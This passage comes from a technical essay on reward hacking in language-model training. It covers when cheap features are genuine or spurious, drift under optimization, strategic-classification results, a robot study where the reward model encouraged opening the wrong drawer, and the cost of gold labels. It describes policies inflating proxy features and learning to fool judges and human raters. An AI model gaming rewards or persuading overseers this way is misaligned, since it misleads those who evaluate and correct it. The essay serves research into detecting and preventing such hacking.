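These image features do not count as genuine under the definition used for answers, because altering a few pixels does not turn a dog into a cat. Ignoring them still lowers accuracy on unmanipulated images. The same tradeoff arises for a reward model when a feature predicts quality in ordinary answers but a policy can imitate it. The image example probably overstates the danger, since its attacker pushes every feature towards the wrong label, while a policy changes a feature to increase its reward and may improve the answer at the same time.

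### A feature that is useful up to a point

A feature can be genuine over one range and spurious over the next, as length was in the egg example. Suppose the true quality of an answer depends on a feature $f$, perhaps the amount of detail, through

$$q(f) = 2f - f^2$$

and the reward model pays $f$ itself. Quality is 0.96 at $f = 0.8$, reaches its maximum of 1 at $f = 1$, returns to 0 at $f = 2$ and is −1.25 at $f = 2.5$.

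The reward model could have learned this from perfectly accurate comparisons, as in Gao and colleagues' length example. If annotators saw only answers with $f$ between 0 and 1, a reward of $f$ ranks every pair of those answers correctly.

Whether training goes too far depends on the optimization pressure. Suppose $f$ is normally distributed among the reference policy's answers, with mean 0 and variance 1. By the drift formula, the trained policy's average $f$ is $1/\beta$. The variance stays at 1, so average quality changes by $2/\beta - 1/\beta^2$.

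| $\beta$ | Average of $f$ | Gain in proxy reward | Change in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.8 | 0.8 | +0.96 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | +1.00 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | −1.25 |

The feature and the reward model are the same in every row, and only the optimization pressure differs. A developer who saw the last row, decided the feature was spurious, and removed it from the reward would lose the improvement in the first two rows.

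The best-of-*n* curve that Gao and colleagues fitted has the same shape, but it is a function of distance from the starting policy instead of the feature. It combines the effects of all features, so we can't tell from it which ones have been pushed too far.

A feature's useful range can also change as the policy improves. When Shao and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B for correct answers, code reasoning, which helped the starting model, became more common at first. It then declined and mattered less as the model got better at solving problems in words.

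### When a cheap feature is genuine

These cases suggest that a cheap feature is genuine when it meets three conditions:

1. Changing the feature changes true quality. A correlation in ordinary answers isn't enough, as the image features show. Code reasoning probably meets this condition in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, because forcing the model to write code improved its results.
2. The feature is still within its useful range. The relevant measure is whether a further increase would help, so a large improvement since the start of training can hide recent harm.
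3. The feature is cheap because the policy has the underlying quality, and not because the policy can produce the feature without it.

Cost asymmetry tests the third condition, although training can change the result. None of the conditions concerns how fast a feature rises or how little divergence it uses. A feature that is easy to inflate could equally reflect a skill the policy already has or a trick it can easily perform.

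### False accusations and missed exploits

A developer who can't be sure about a feature has to compare the harm from two mistakes. Suppressing a genuine feature loses an improvement worth $F$. Leaving a spurious one in place does damage worth $M$. If the probability that the feature is spurious is $P$, suppressing it is the better choice when

$$P > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

In the earlier example of accuracy and length, training gained 1.04 in true reward when people valued length as much as the reward model did, and would have gained only 0.04 without the reward for length. Wrongly removing that reward therefore loses 1.0. When people mildly disliked length, training lost 0.16 but would have gained 0.04 without the reward for length, so wrongly keeping it loses 0.2. Removing it raises expected true reward only if the chance that people dislike length is above 83%.

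A stronger dislike of long answers would lower that threshold, and so would a limit on the feature's useful range. With a limited range, wrongly calling the feature spurious can lose no more than the peak improvement, while the damage from a missed exploit keeps growing under stronger optimization. In the quadratic example, suppressing the feature can lose at most 1 point of quality, but leaving it in place loses 1.25 points at $f = 2.5$ and 8 points at $f = 4$.

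A warning that an answer is a hack becomes less trustworthy as the reward and the policy improve, because hacks become rarer. In the experiments by Yao and colleagues, the judge classified 42.6% of the smallest model's answers as hacks under the weakest reward, but only 11.9% of the largest model's under a better one. Suppose a test catches 90% of hacks and wrongly flags 20% of the other answers. In the first setting, 77% of the flagged answers would be hacks. In the second, only 38% would be, so a developer who trained the reward model to score every flagged answer lower would mostly be penalizing answers that aren't hacks.

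Mistaking a genuine feature for a spurious one may also be harder to notice than the opposite error. Readers can see padding or repeated apologies in an output, but they can't easily see the detail that a policy has stopped including. Lamparth and colleagues use the word *overcorrection* for a bias correction that lowers true reward without pushing the policy towards another spurious feature. They reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found none that reported enough evidence to show a correction had succeeded. They recommend testing each correction with at least two reference policies, under best-of-*n* selection or policy training, and reporting correctness together with the drift in length, confidence and flattery.

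Developers can also reduce or cap a reward instead of keeping it unchanged or removing it. The adjusted scoring rule from Björkegren and colleagues, for example, kept a smaller weight on outgoing texts. If a feature is useful only up to a point, a developer can stop rewarding increases beyond it, as the factuality score does after $K$ facts. A smaller weight reduces the harm from wrongly keeping or removing the reward. A cap still rewards early improvement, but it suppresses useful detail if set too low and allows padding if set too high.

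## Whether the test can do without a gold reference

If Claims A and B are right, spurious features can be found without anyone judging the answers. Yet almost all the methods that correct reward models in practice use some outside measure of quality, even if a crude one. A short argument shows that they have to, but not how little outside information would be enough.

### The argument against drift alone

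The argument has three premises:

1. A feature's drift depends on the learned reward, the reference policy and the training procedure.
2. The same reward, reference policy and procedure are compatible with different true values for the feature.
3. Whether a feature is spurious depends on its true value.

It follows that drift alone cannot show whether a feature is spurious.

The first premise extends the idealized drift formula to real training, where the choice of algorithm also affects how far a feature moves. What people value is still not among the causes of that movement, because their preferences reach the policy only through the reward model.

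The second premise rests on the example in which identical trained policies were worth 1.04 or 0.04 in true reward, depending on whether people valued length. The reward model learned from people's choices, so the two cases are not equally likely, but this objection to the example counts against Claim A. If the annotators' comparisons are at all reliable, a positive learned weight is evidence that people like the feature. Features that rise in training tend to have positive weights, so their rise should, if anything, make us slightly more confident that they are genuine. To suspect one of them, we need a separate reason to think that the reward model is wrong about it.

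The third premise is part of the definition of "spurious". A developer who redefined the word to mean "fast-growing" would have no reason to suppress spurious features.

The same argument applies to Claim B, because measurements of divergence, computation or reasoning effort also don't depend on what people value. Cost asymmetry carries information about quality, but calculating it requires someone to sort answers into good and bad.

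### Learning from people who game the rule

Drift becomes informative when someone can observe quality afterwards. Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues (2021), in *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics*, study a decision-maker who does not know which features matter and keeps refitting a scoring rule as people respond to it. In their example, a university's records show that both school grades and the make of the parents' car predict success. If the university rewards expensive cars, applicants will rent them, cars will stop predicting success, and the next rule will give them less weight. If it rewards grades, applicants will study harder and do better at university, and grades will keep their weight.

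In the formal model, a person's outcome is a weighted sum of their features plus random noise. A feature is *meaningful* if its true weight is not zero. The decision-maker announces estimated weights $w$, and each person spends a budget $B$ on raising their score. Changing feature $k$ by one unit costs $c_k$, so a unit of money spent on it raises the score by $|w_k|/c_k$. Each person therefore spends everything on the feature with the largest ratio, and changes it by

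$$\Delta_k = \mathrm{sign}(w_k)\,\frac{B}{c_k}$$

The decision-maker sees the changed features and the true outcomes, and after each batch of people refits the weights to all the data so far by least squares.

Suppose two features are equal in each person before anyone responds to a rule, and only feature 1 affects the outcome, with a true weight of 1. Weights of 1 and 0 fit the data perfectly, but so do 0.5 and 0.5, or any other pair that adds up to 1. We can't identify the true weights by collecting more data of the same kind.

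Now let the decision-maker announce weights of 0.5 and 0.5. Feature 1 costs 1 per unit to change, feature 2 costs 0.25, and everyone has a budget of 0.2. The ratios are 0.5 and 2, so everyone raises feature 2 by 0.8. Someone who had 0.1 on both features now has 0.1 and 0.9. The rule predicts an outcome of 0.5, but the outcome is still 0.1. To fit the new data, the weights must satisfy

$$w_1 x + w_2\,(x + 0.8) = x$$

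for every starting value $x$, which is possible only if $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 0$. One round of gaming settles what no amount of ordinary data could.

If the costs are swapped, so that the meaningful feature is easier to inflate, everyone raises feature 1 by 0.8. The outcome also rises by 0.8, and the refit again gives weights of 1 and 0. In both cases, the feature that is easier to inflate moved by the same amount at the same cost. Claim B therefore implies that it is spurious both times, which is wrong in the second case.

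Bechavod and colleagues prove that, with large enough batches, the estimated weights are very likely to be close to the true ones for every feature that people have changed. If the decision-maker chooses between equally good fits in a suitable way, it recovers all the weights after as many batches as there are features. Quadrupling the number of people halves the bound on the error, and doubling the number of features roughly triples it.

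The guarantee covers only features that people changed. Suppose there are three identical features, only the first is meaningful, and people change only that one. The data then show that its weight is 1, but the other two weights need only cancel out. Weights of 5 and −5 would predict as well as 0 and 0 until someone changed one of those two features.

The process can also get stuck. In another example from the paper, two features have true weights of 1 and 2, everyone starts at zero on both, and the first rule happens to put more weight on feature 1. Everyone changes feature 1, so the data contain nothing about feature 2. When several fits are equally good, a common choice is the one with the smallest weights, which here is 1 and 0. People then change feature 1 again, the refit gives the same answer, and nobody discovers that feature 2 is more valuable. Bechavod and colleagues avoid this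 by adding a large weight in a direction the data have not covered, so that people try something new. The equivalent in reward training would be to reward a policy heavily for an untested feature to see whether its answers improve. A developer could do that in an experiment but would not want to release the resulting policy.

People also have to change the feature itself, not just a sign of it. If students cheat in an exam, their scores rise without their knowledge improving, but this doesn't show whether studying works. Similarly, a policy can write "I have checked this result" without checking it. If quality does not improve, the data show that the phrase is worthless, but not that checking is worthless.

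Finally, each person in the model changes one feature without affecting the others. A trained policy changes many features at once, which gives much less information. Suppose training adds 2 units of length and 1 unit of worked examples, and a gold reference shows that quality rises by 1. Length could be worth 0.5 per unit and examples nothing, or examples could be worth 1 per unit and length nothing. A second run, with a reward function that no longer rewards length, might add 1 unit of examples and only 0.2 of length. Quality would then rise by 0.1 in the first case and 1 in the second. The paper's guarantee likewise weakens as changes become more correlated, and it disappears if two features always change together.

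The university gets its gold reference without extra effort, because students eventually graduate or fail. Most of a language model's answers don't automatically lead to such an outcome, so someone has to judge them.

### Labels on ordinary answers are not enough

The two identical features also show that it matters which answers have gold labels, because the decision-maker knew everyone's true outcome from the start and still could not tell which feature mattered.

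Miller and colleagues prove a more general result. They consider a procedure that takes data on features and outcomes, along with how hard each feature is to change, and returns a scoring rule that makes people improve, or reports failure if no such rule exists. Anyone with this procedure could use it to discover which variables cause which.

Suppose we know that the number of worked steps in an answer and its correctness are directly linked, but not which causes the other. We treat correctness as the outcome and let writers change only the number of steps. If steps cause correctness, some rule will improve the answers, and the procedure will find it. If correctness causes steps, perhaps because writers who know the solution explain it more fully, no rule can help and the procedure will fail. Using the procedure once therefore determines the direction of one link, and repeating it determines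 the direction of every link, assuming that each cause can be adjusted in a way that improves its effect on average.

Observational data generally cannot reveal the direction of causes, so no procedure can design good incentives from such data alone. Miller and colleagues stress that their results are "not hardness results per se", since experiments can supply the missing knowledge. For a reward model, the gold reference therefore has to judge answers in which the feature has been deliberately increased or reduced, because labelling more answers from the reference policy may never settle the question.

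*Discovering Optimal Scoring Mechanisms in Causal Strategic Prediction* (Yan, Gupta and Lipton, 2023) shows how to learn causes from people's responses to scoring rules when features affect one another. An institution announces a rule, observes people's responses and the outcomes, then chooses the next rule to reveal more. For one broad class of costs, it can work out the whole causal network in as many rounds as there are variables. The method assumes that the institution already knows which variables are linked, that no hidden factor influences several of them, and that people understand the causes and respond as well as they can. A policy in training may not meet the last assumption, because it moves in small steps that need not lead to the best response.

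They also find, as Miller and colleagues did, that rewarding a feature can improve quality even when the feature is only an effect of quality. So knowing that a feature is only an effect is not enough to decide whether a developer should stop rewarding it.

Others replace the missing labels with an assumption. In *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026), a rule must be designed before anyone can see the outcomes of people who respond to it. The researchers assume that the chance of a good outcome for someone with given features is the same before and after people change their features, and that it never falls as a feature rises. They can then estimate everything from the old data. They consider this assumption reasonable when features are skills or substantive credentials rather than mere signals.

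For answers, that assumption would settle the question in advance. Suppose 400-word answers were good in the old data because their writers had a lot to say. The assumption implies that a 100-word answer padded to 400 words would be just as good.

### A robot that opens the wrong drawer

*CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a recent robotics study, seems to offer a repair that needs no labels. The researchers trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward came from Robometer, a model that estimates from pictures of the attempt whether the robot followed the instruction. The robot sometimes opened the upper drawer instead, which the researchers call a wrong-object failure.

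Before this training, 17.2% of attempts succeeded and 14.1% were wrong-object failures. The table gives the changes in percentage points after training on different rewards.

| Reward | Successes | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| The simulator's record of task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer with re-rendered pictures | +14.1 | +1.9 |

Under Robometer, the outcome people wanted and the one they did not want increased by almost the same amount. Both would count as spurious under Claim A.

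The drift formula explains the result. When optimization is weak, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is higher than that of the attempts it can replace. Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 for all attempts, so both outcomes should become more common. Its AUC for separating successes from wrong-object failures was only 0.54. The usual measure, its AUC for separating successes from all failures, was higher, at 0.85, because most failures achieved very little and were easy to recognize.

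In a second task, the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a block while ignoring a similar cube. Before training, the researchers used the formula to predict that Robometer would encourage stacking the wrong cube in one of three arrangements. In that arrangement, wrong-cube stacks rose from 20% to 69% of attempts. In the other two, they fell from 18% to zero. Across nine studies of the two tasks, the formula always correctly predicted whether wrong-object failures would grow more than under a true reward. The researchers made seven of these predictions before training.

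Drift is therefore quite predictable from the starting policy and the reward. But someone has to label which attempts are wrong-object failures before comparing their scores. Without those labels, the formula predicts only that two kinds of high-scoring attempt will become more common.

The repair does not use these labels. After each attempt, the simulator returns every object that the instruction does not name to its starting position, then re-renders the images for Robometer to score. An upper drawer that the robot opened by mistake appears closed in the new images. Wrong-object failures then scored 0.19 on average, below the overall average of 0.27, while successes still scored 0.61. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, training with the re-rendered images eliminated wrong-cube stacks and raised success from 19% to 82%. On a real robot, wrong-drawer failures made up 24.2%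 of 120 trials after training with Robometer and 10.8% after training with the re-rendered images.

No person judged those attempts, but the method still uses information about what people want. It relies on a complete record of where every object was, and on the rule that objects not mentioned in the instruction should not earn reward. That rule acts as the gold reference for this kind of failure. Robometer could not supply that rule. When the researchers scored the same attempts under the instruction to open the top drawer and subtracted those scores from the original ones, wrong-object failures ranked above successes.

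The rule also has to fit the task. The researchers tried giving no reward whenever another object moved by more than a millimetre. In 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes, another drawer had moved that far, and training on the stricter rule reduced successes from 88 to 25 in 512 attempts. The re-rendering rule could fail on an instruction to take a cup from a cupboard, because the robot must open the cupboard door, which the instruction doesn't mention.

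The unrequested parts of a written answer are harder to reset. A developer could delete a paragraph on nutrition from an answer about boiling an egg, but would first have to decide that the user did not want it.

### What each method trusts

Other researchers build the reference into the task. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) plants exploits in text-based games, so a program can detect with certainty when a model uses one. The method gives no information about exploits that nobody planted.

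Wang and colleagues note that the true reward is often unavailable, so many methods for finding or correcting spurious rewards rely on something less certain.

| Method | What it trusts in place of true quality | How that can fail |
|---|---|---|
| R2M | The reward model's own ranking | A consistent bias confirms itself |
| Adv-RM | A second reward model | Both models make the same mistake |
| Imitation learning and SPIN | Human-written answers | The policy becomes better than the writers |
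| REFORM | Which policy wrote the answer | The policy trained to be bad sometimes writes a good answer |
| Tamber and colleagues | The original preference label, which edits are assumed not to change | The label was wrong, or an edit improved the answer |
| ARA | Preferred answers that passed ground-truth checks | An exploit resembles the preferred answers |
| Beigi and colleagues | A collection of known exploits | Nobody has recognized the exploit yet |
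| TRACE | The starting model's average score | That model already cheats, or the trained one becomes quicker honestly |
| Björkegren and colleagues | Survey answers, and payments that reveal costs | Changing the behaviour also changes the outcome |
| Audits of a verifier | The correctness of sampled answers | The sample misses a kind of hack |
| Bechavod and colleagues | Outcomes after people respond | Nobody changes the feature, or people only fake it |
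| Luo and colleagues | The objects named in the instruction | The task requires moving something else |

The most important requirement for the trusted source is that it make different mistakes from the reward model. Suppose a reward model always prefers padded answers. A judge who correctly prefers the shorter version only 70% of the time will expose the bias after a few dozen comparisons, whereas a judge who is right 95% of the time overall but also prefers padded answers will never expose it.

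### The price of gold labels

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a feature affects quality. They could prepare two groups of answers that differ only in that feature and ask the gold reference to score them. With $n$ answers in each group, the difference between the average scores has a standard error of $\sqrt{2/n}$ standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of $\delta$ standard deviations, at the usual 5% significance level, the developer needs

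$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{\delta^2}$$

For $\delta = 0.2$, this gives about 390 labelled answers per group. A difference of that size is easy to miss, since a random answer from the better group is better than one from the other group only 56% of the time. Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many labels, while an effect of 0.5 standard deviations takes only about 63 per group.

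Comparing two versions of the same answer takes half as many labels as comparing different answers, if the scores of the two versions have a correlation of 0.5. About 196 pairs are then enough. However, it is difficult to edit an answer so that only one feature changes.

Gross exploits therefore take far fewer human judgments to confirm than subtle ones. Bukharin and colleagues asked people to judge 50 pairs per method. By a similar calculation, 50 pairs reliably reveal a preference only if it is about 70% to 30% or stronger. That sample was plenty for answers with nonsense in the middle, but it would often miss a modest bias towards length or confidence, the kind that ordinary training tends to inflate.

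Drift can reduce the number of gold labels needed by showing which features to test first. At 390 answers per group, testing 50 features takes about 39,000 labels, while testing the five that drifted furthest takes about 3,900. The difference grows after correcting for false alarms, which become more likely as more features are tested. Keeping the chance of any false alarm across all the tests to 5% takes about 850 answers per group for 50 features, or 85,000 labels in total, and about 580 per group for five features, or 5,800 in total. Choosing the five by drift does not bias the tests, because drift does not depend on the gold labels.

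The most-inflated features are a sensible place to start. The damage from a feature is roughly its drift multiplied by how much the reward model over-rewards each unit, so a feature that has hardly moved has usually done little harm. But a small drift can matter when each instance is very harmful. For example, a developer should investigate if dangerous medical advice rises from 0.1% of answers to 0.3%. A feature that is stable now may also move later, when optimization pressure is stronger.

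Luo and colleagues ran a check before training that needed 120 to 512 labelled attempts by the starting policy. One training run used 5,040 attempts, so labelling them all would have required about 10 to 40 times as many labels. They note that on a real robot, a person could label the smaller set by watching videos. But the check tests for a type of failure that someone has already described.

### Fooling the gold reference

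The gold reference can be gamed too. Confident but wrong answers can persuade human raters, broken programs can pass tests, and model judges have biases. If every reference had to be checked against a better one, the checking would never end, but an imperfect reference can still be useful if it is harder to game than the reward model.

The added difficulty depends on the optimization pressure. Suppose a policy trains directly on a judge's scores. The judge scores a small share of the reference policy's answers one point too high, and all other answers score the same. Under the reweighting formula, training multiplies the odds of an overscored answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. The table gives the share of overscored answers after training.

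| $\beta$ | Judge initially fooled by 1 answer in 100 | Judge initially fooled by 1 answer in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.0003% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 2.2% |
| 0.05 | nearly 100% | 99.8% |

At $\beta = 0.2$, the second judge could reliably audit a policy trained on the first. At $\beta = 0.05$, a policy trained against either judge produces many answers that the judge overrates. Using the more robust judge only delays this failure, though the delay may be long enough.

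*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates two theorems by Skalse and colleagues on when this problem is unavoidable. If the possible policies include a continuous range in every direction, as they do when a policy can be any distribution over answers, then a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does or rates them all the same. Any useful but imperfect reference can therefore be hacked. If there are only finitely many policies, however, an imperfect proxy that cannot be hacked exists under a mild condition.

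This is a reason to use the gold reference to choose among a few finished policies rather than to train one. The second theorem guarantees only that some safe proxy exists, so a particular panel of raters might still rank the candidates wrongly. But a policy that has not trained on the panel's judgements has had less chance to learn the panel's weaknesses.

The separation is hard to maintain when developers keep collecting new judgements. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied four rounds of this in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model compared pairs of the latest policy's answers to 1,000 prompts. The researchers then trained a new, much smaller reward model and a new policy. This resembles the refitting by Bechavod and colleagues, with a policy in place of the people who respond to the rule.

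The reward models became more robust with each round, and overoptimization tended to shrink. The gains diminished after three rounds with most methods, and all methods still showed a little overoptimization after four. Training each reward model on the comparisons from every round worked much better than using only the latest ones. Some policies that continued from the previous round, instead of starting again, never recovered from early overoptimization.

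The experiment shows that fresh gold labels help when the reference is always right, as the gold model was by construction. With human raters, the reward model would also learn in each round what persuades them. After enough rounds, the policy would be optimizing against the raters themselves, through the reward model.

### The best case for doing without gold

Some errors can be detected without judging the quality of the answers. Fein and colleagues found reward models that were sensitive to the order in which answers appeared. If a model prefers whichever of two answers comes first, it must be wrong at least once. A developer can also remove the effect without any labels by averaging the scores over both orders.

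This works for order because everyone agrees in advance that order should not matter. It does not work for length, confidence or caveats, which sometimes should matter.

Obvious exploits take so few gold labels to detect that a developer hardly notices using them. By the formula above, detecting an effect of two standard deviations takes about four labelled answers per group. If a policy starts apologizing on every prompt, someone who glances at a few answers has done the test. Drift is especially useful here because it draws their attention to the strange answers.

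The more ambitious defence of Claims A and B is statistical. The three premises show that drift cannot prove that a feature is spurious, but it could still make this more likely. Suppose that half of the features a reward model pays for are spurious, and that 80% of these drift strongly in training, compared with 40% of the genuine ones. A feature that drifts strongly then has a 67% chance of being spurious:

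$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.4} = 0.67$$

A developer who knew these rates could use a new feature's drift to judge it without collecting new labels. If wrongly suppressing a feature and wrongly keeping it were equally harmful, suppressing it would be the better choice.

The rates would have to come from features already tested against a gold reference, so the method would reuse old gold labels. They would also have to hold for the new reward model and policy. The nearest available evidence is a count of answers, not features. When Bukharin and colleagues trained policies for three times the best duration, people judged the results worse in only about a fifth of pairs.
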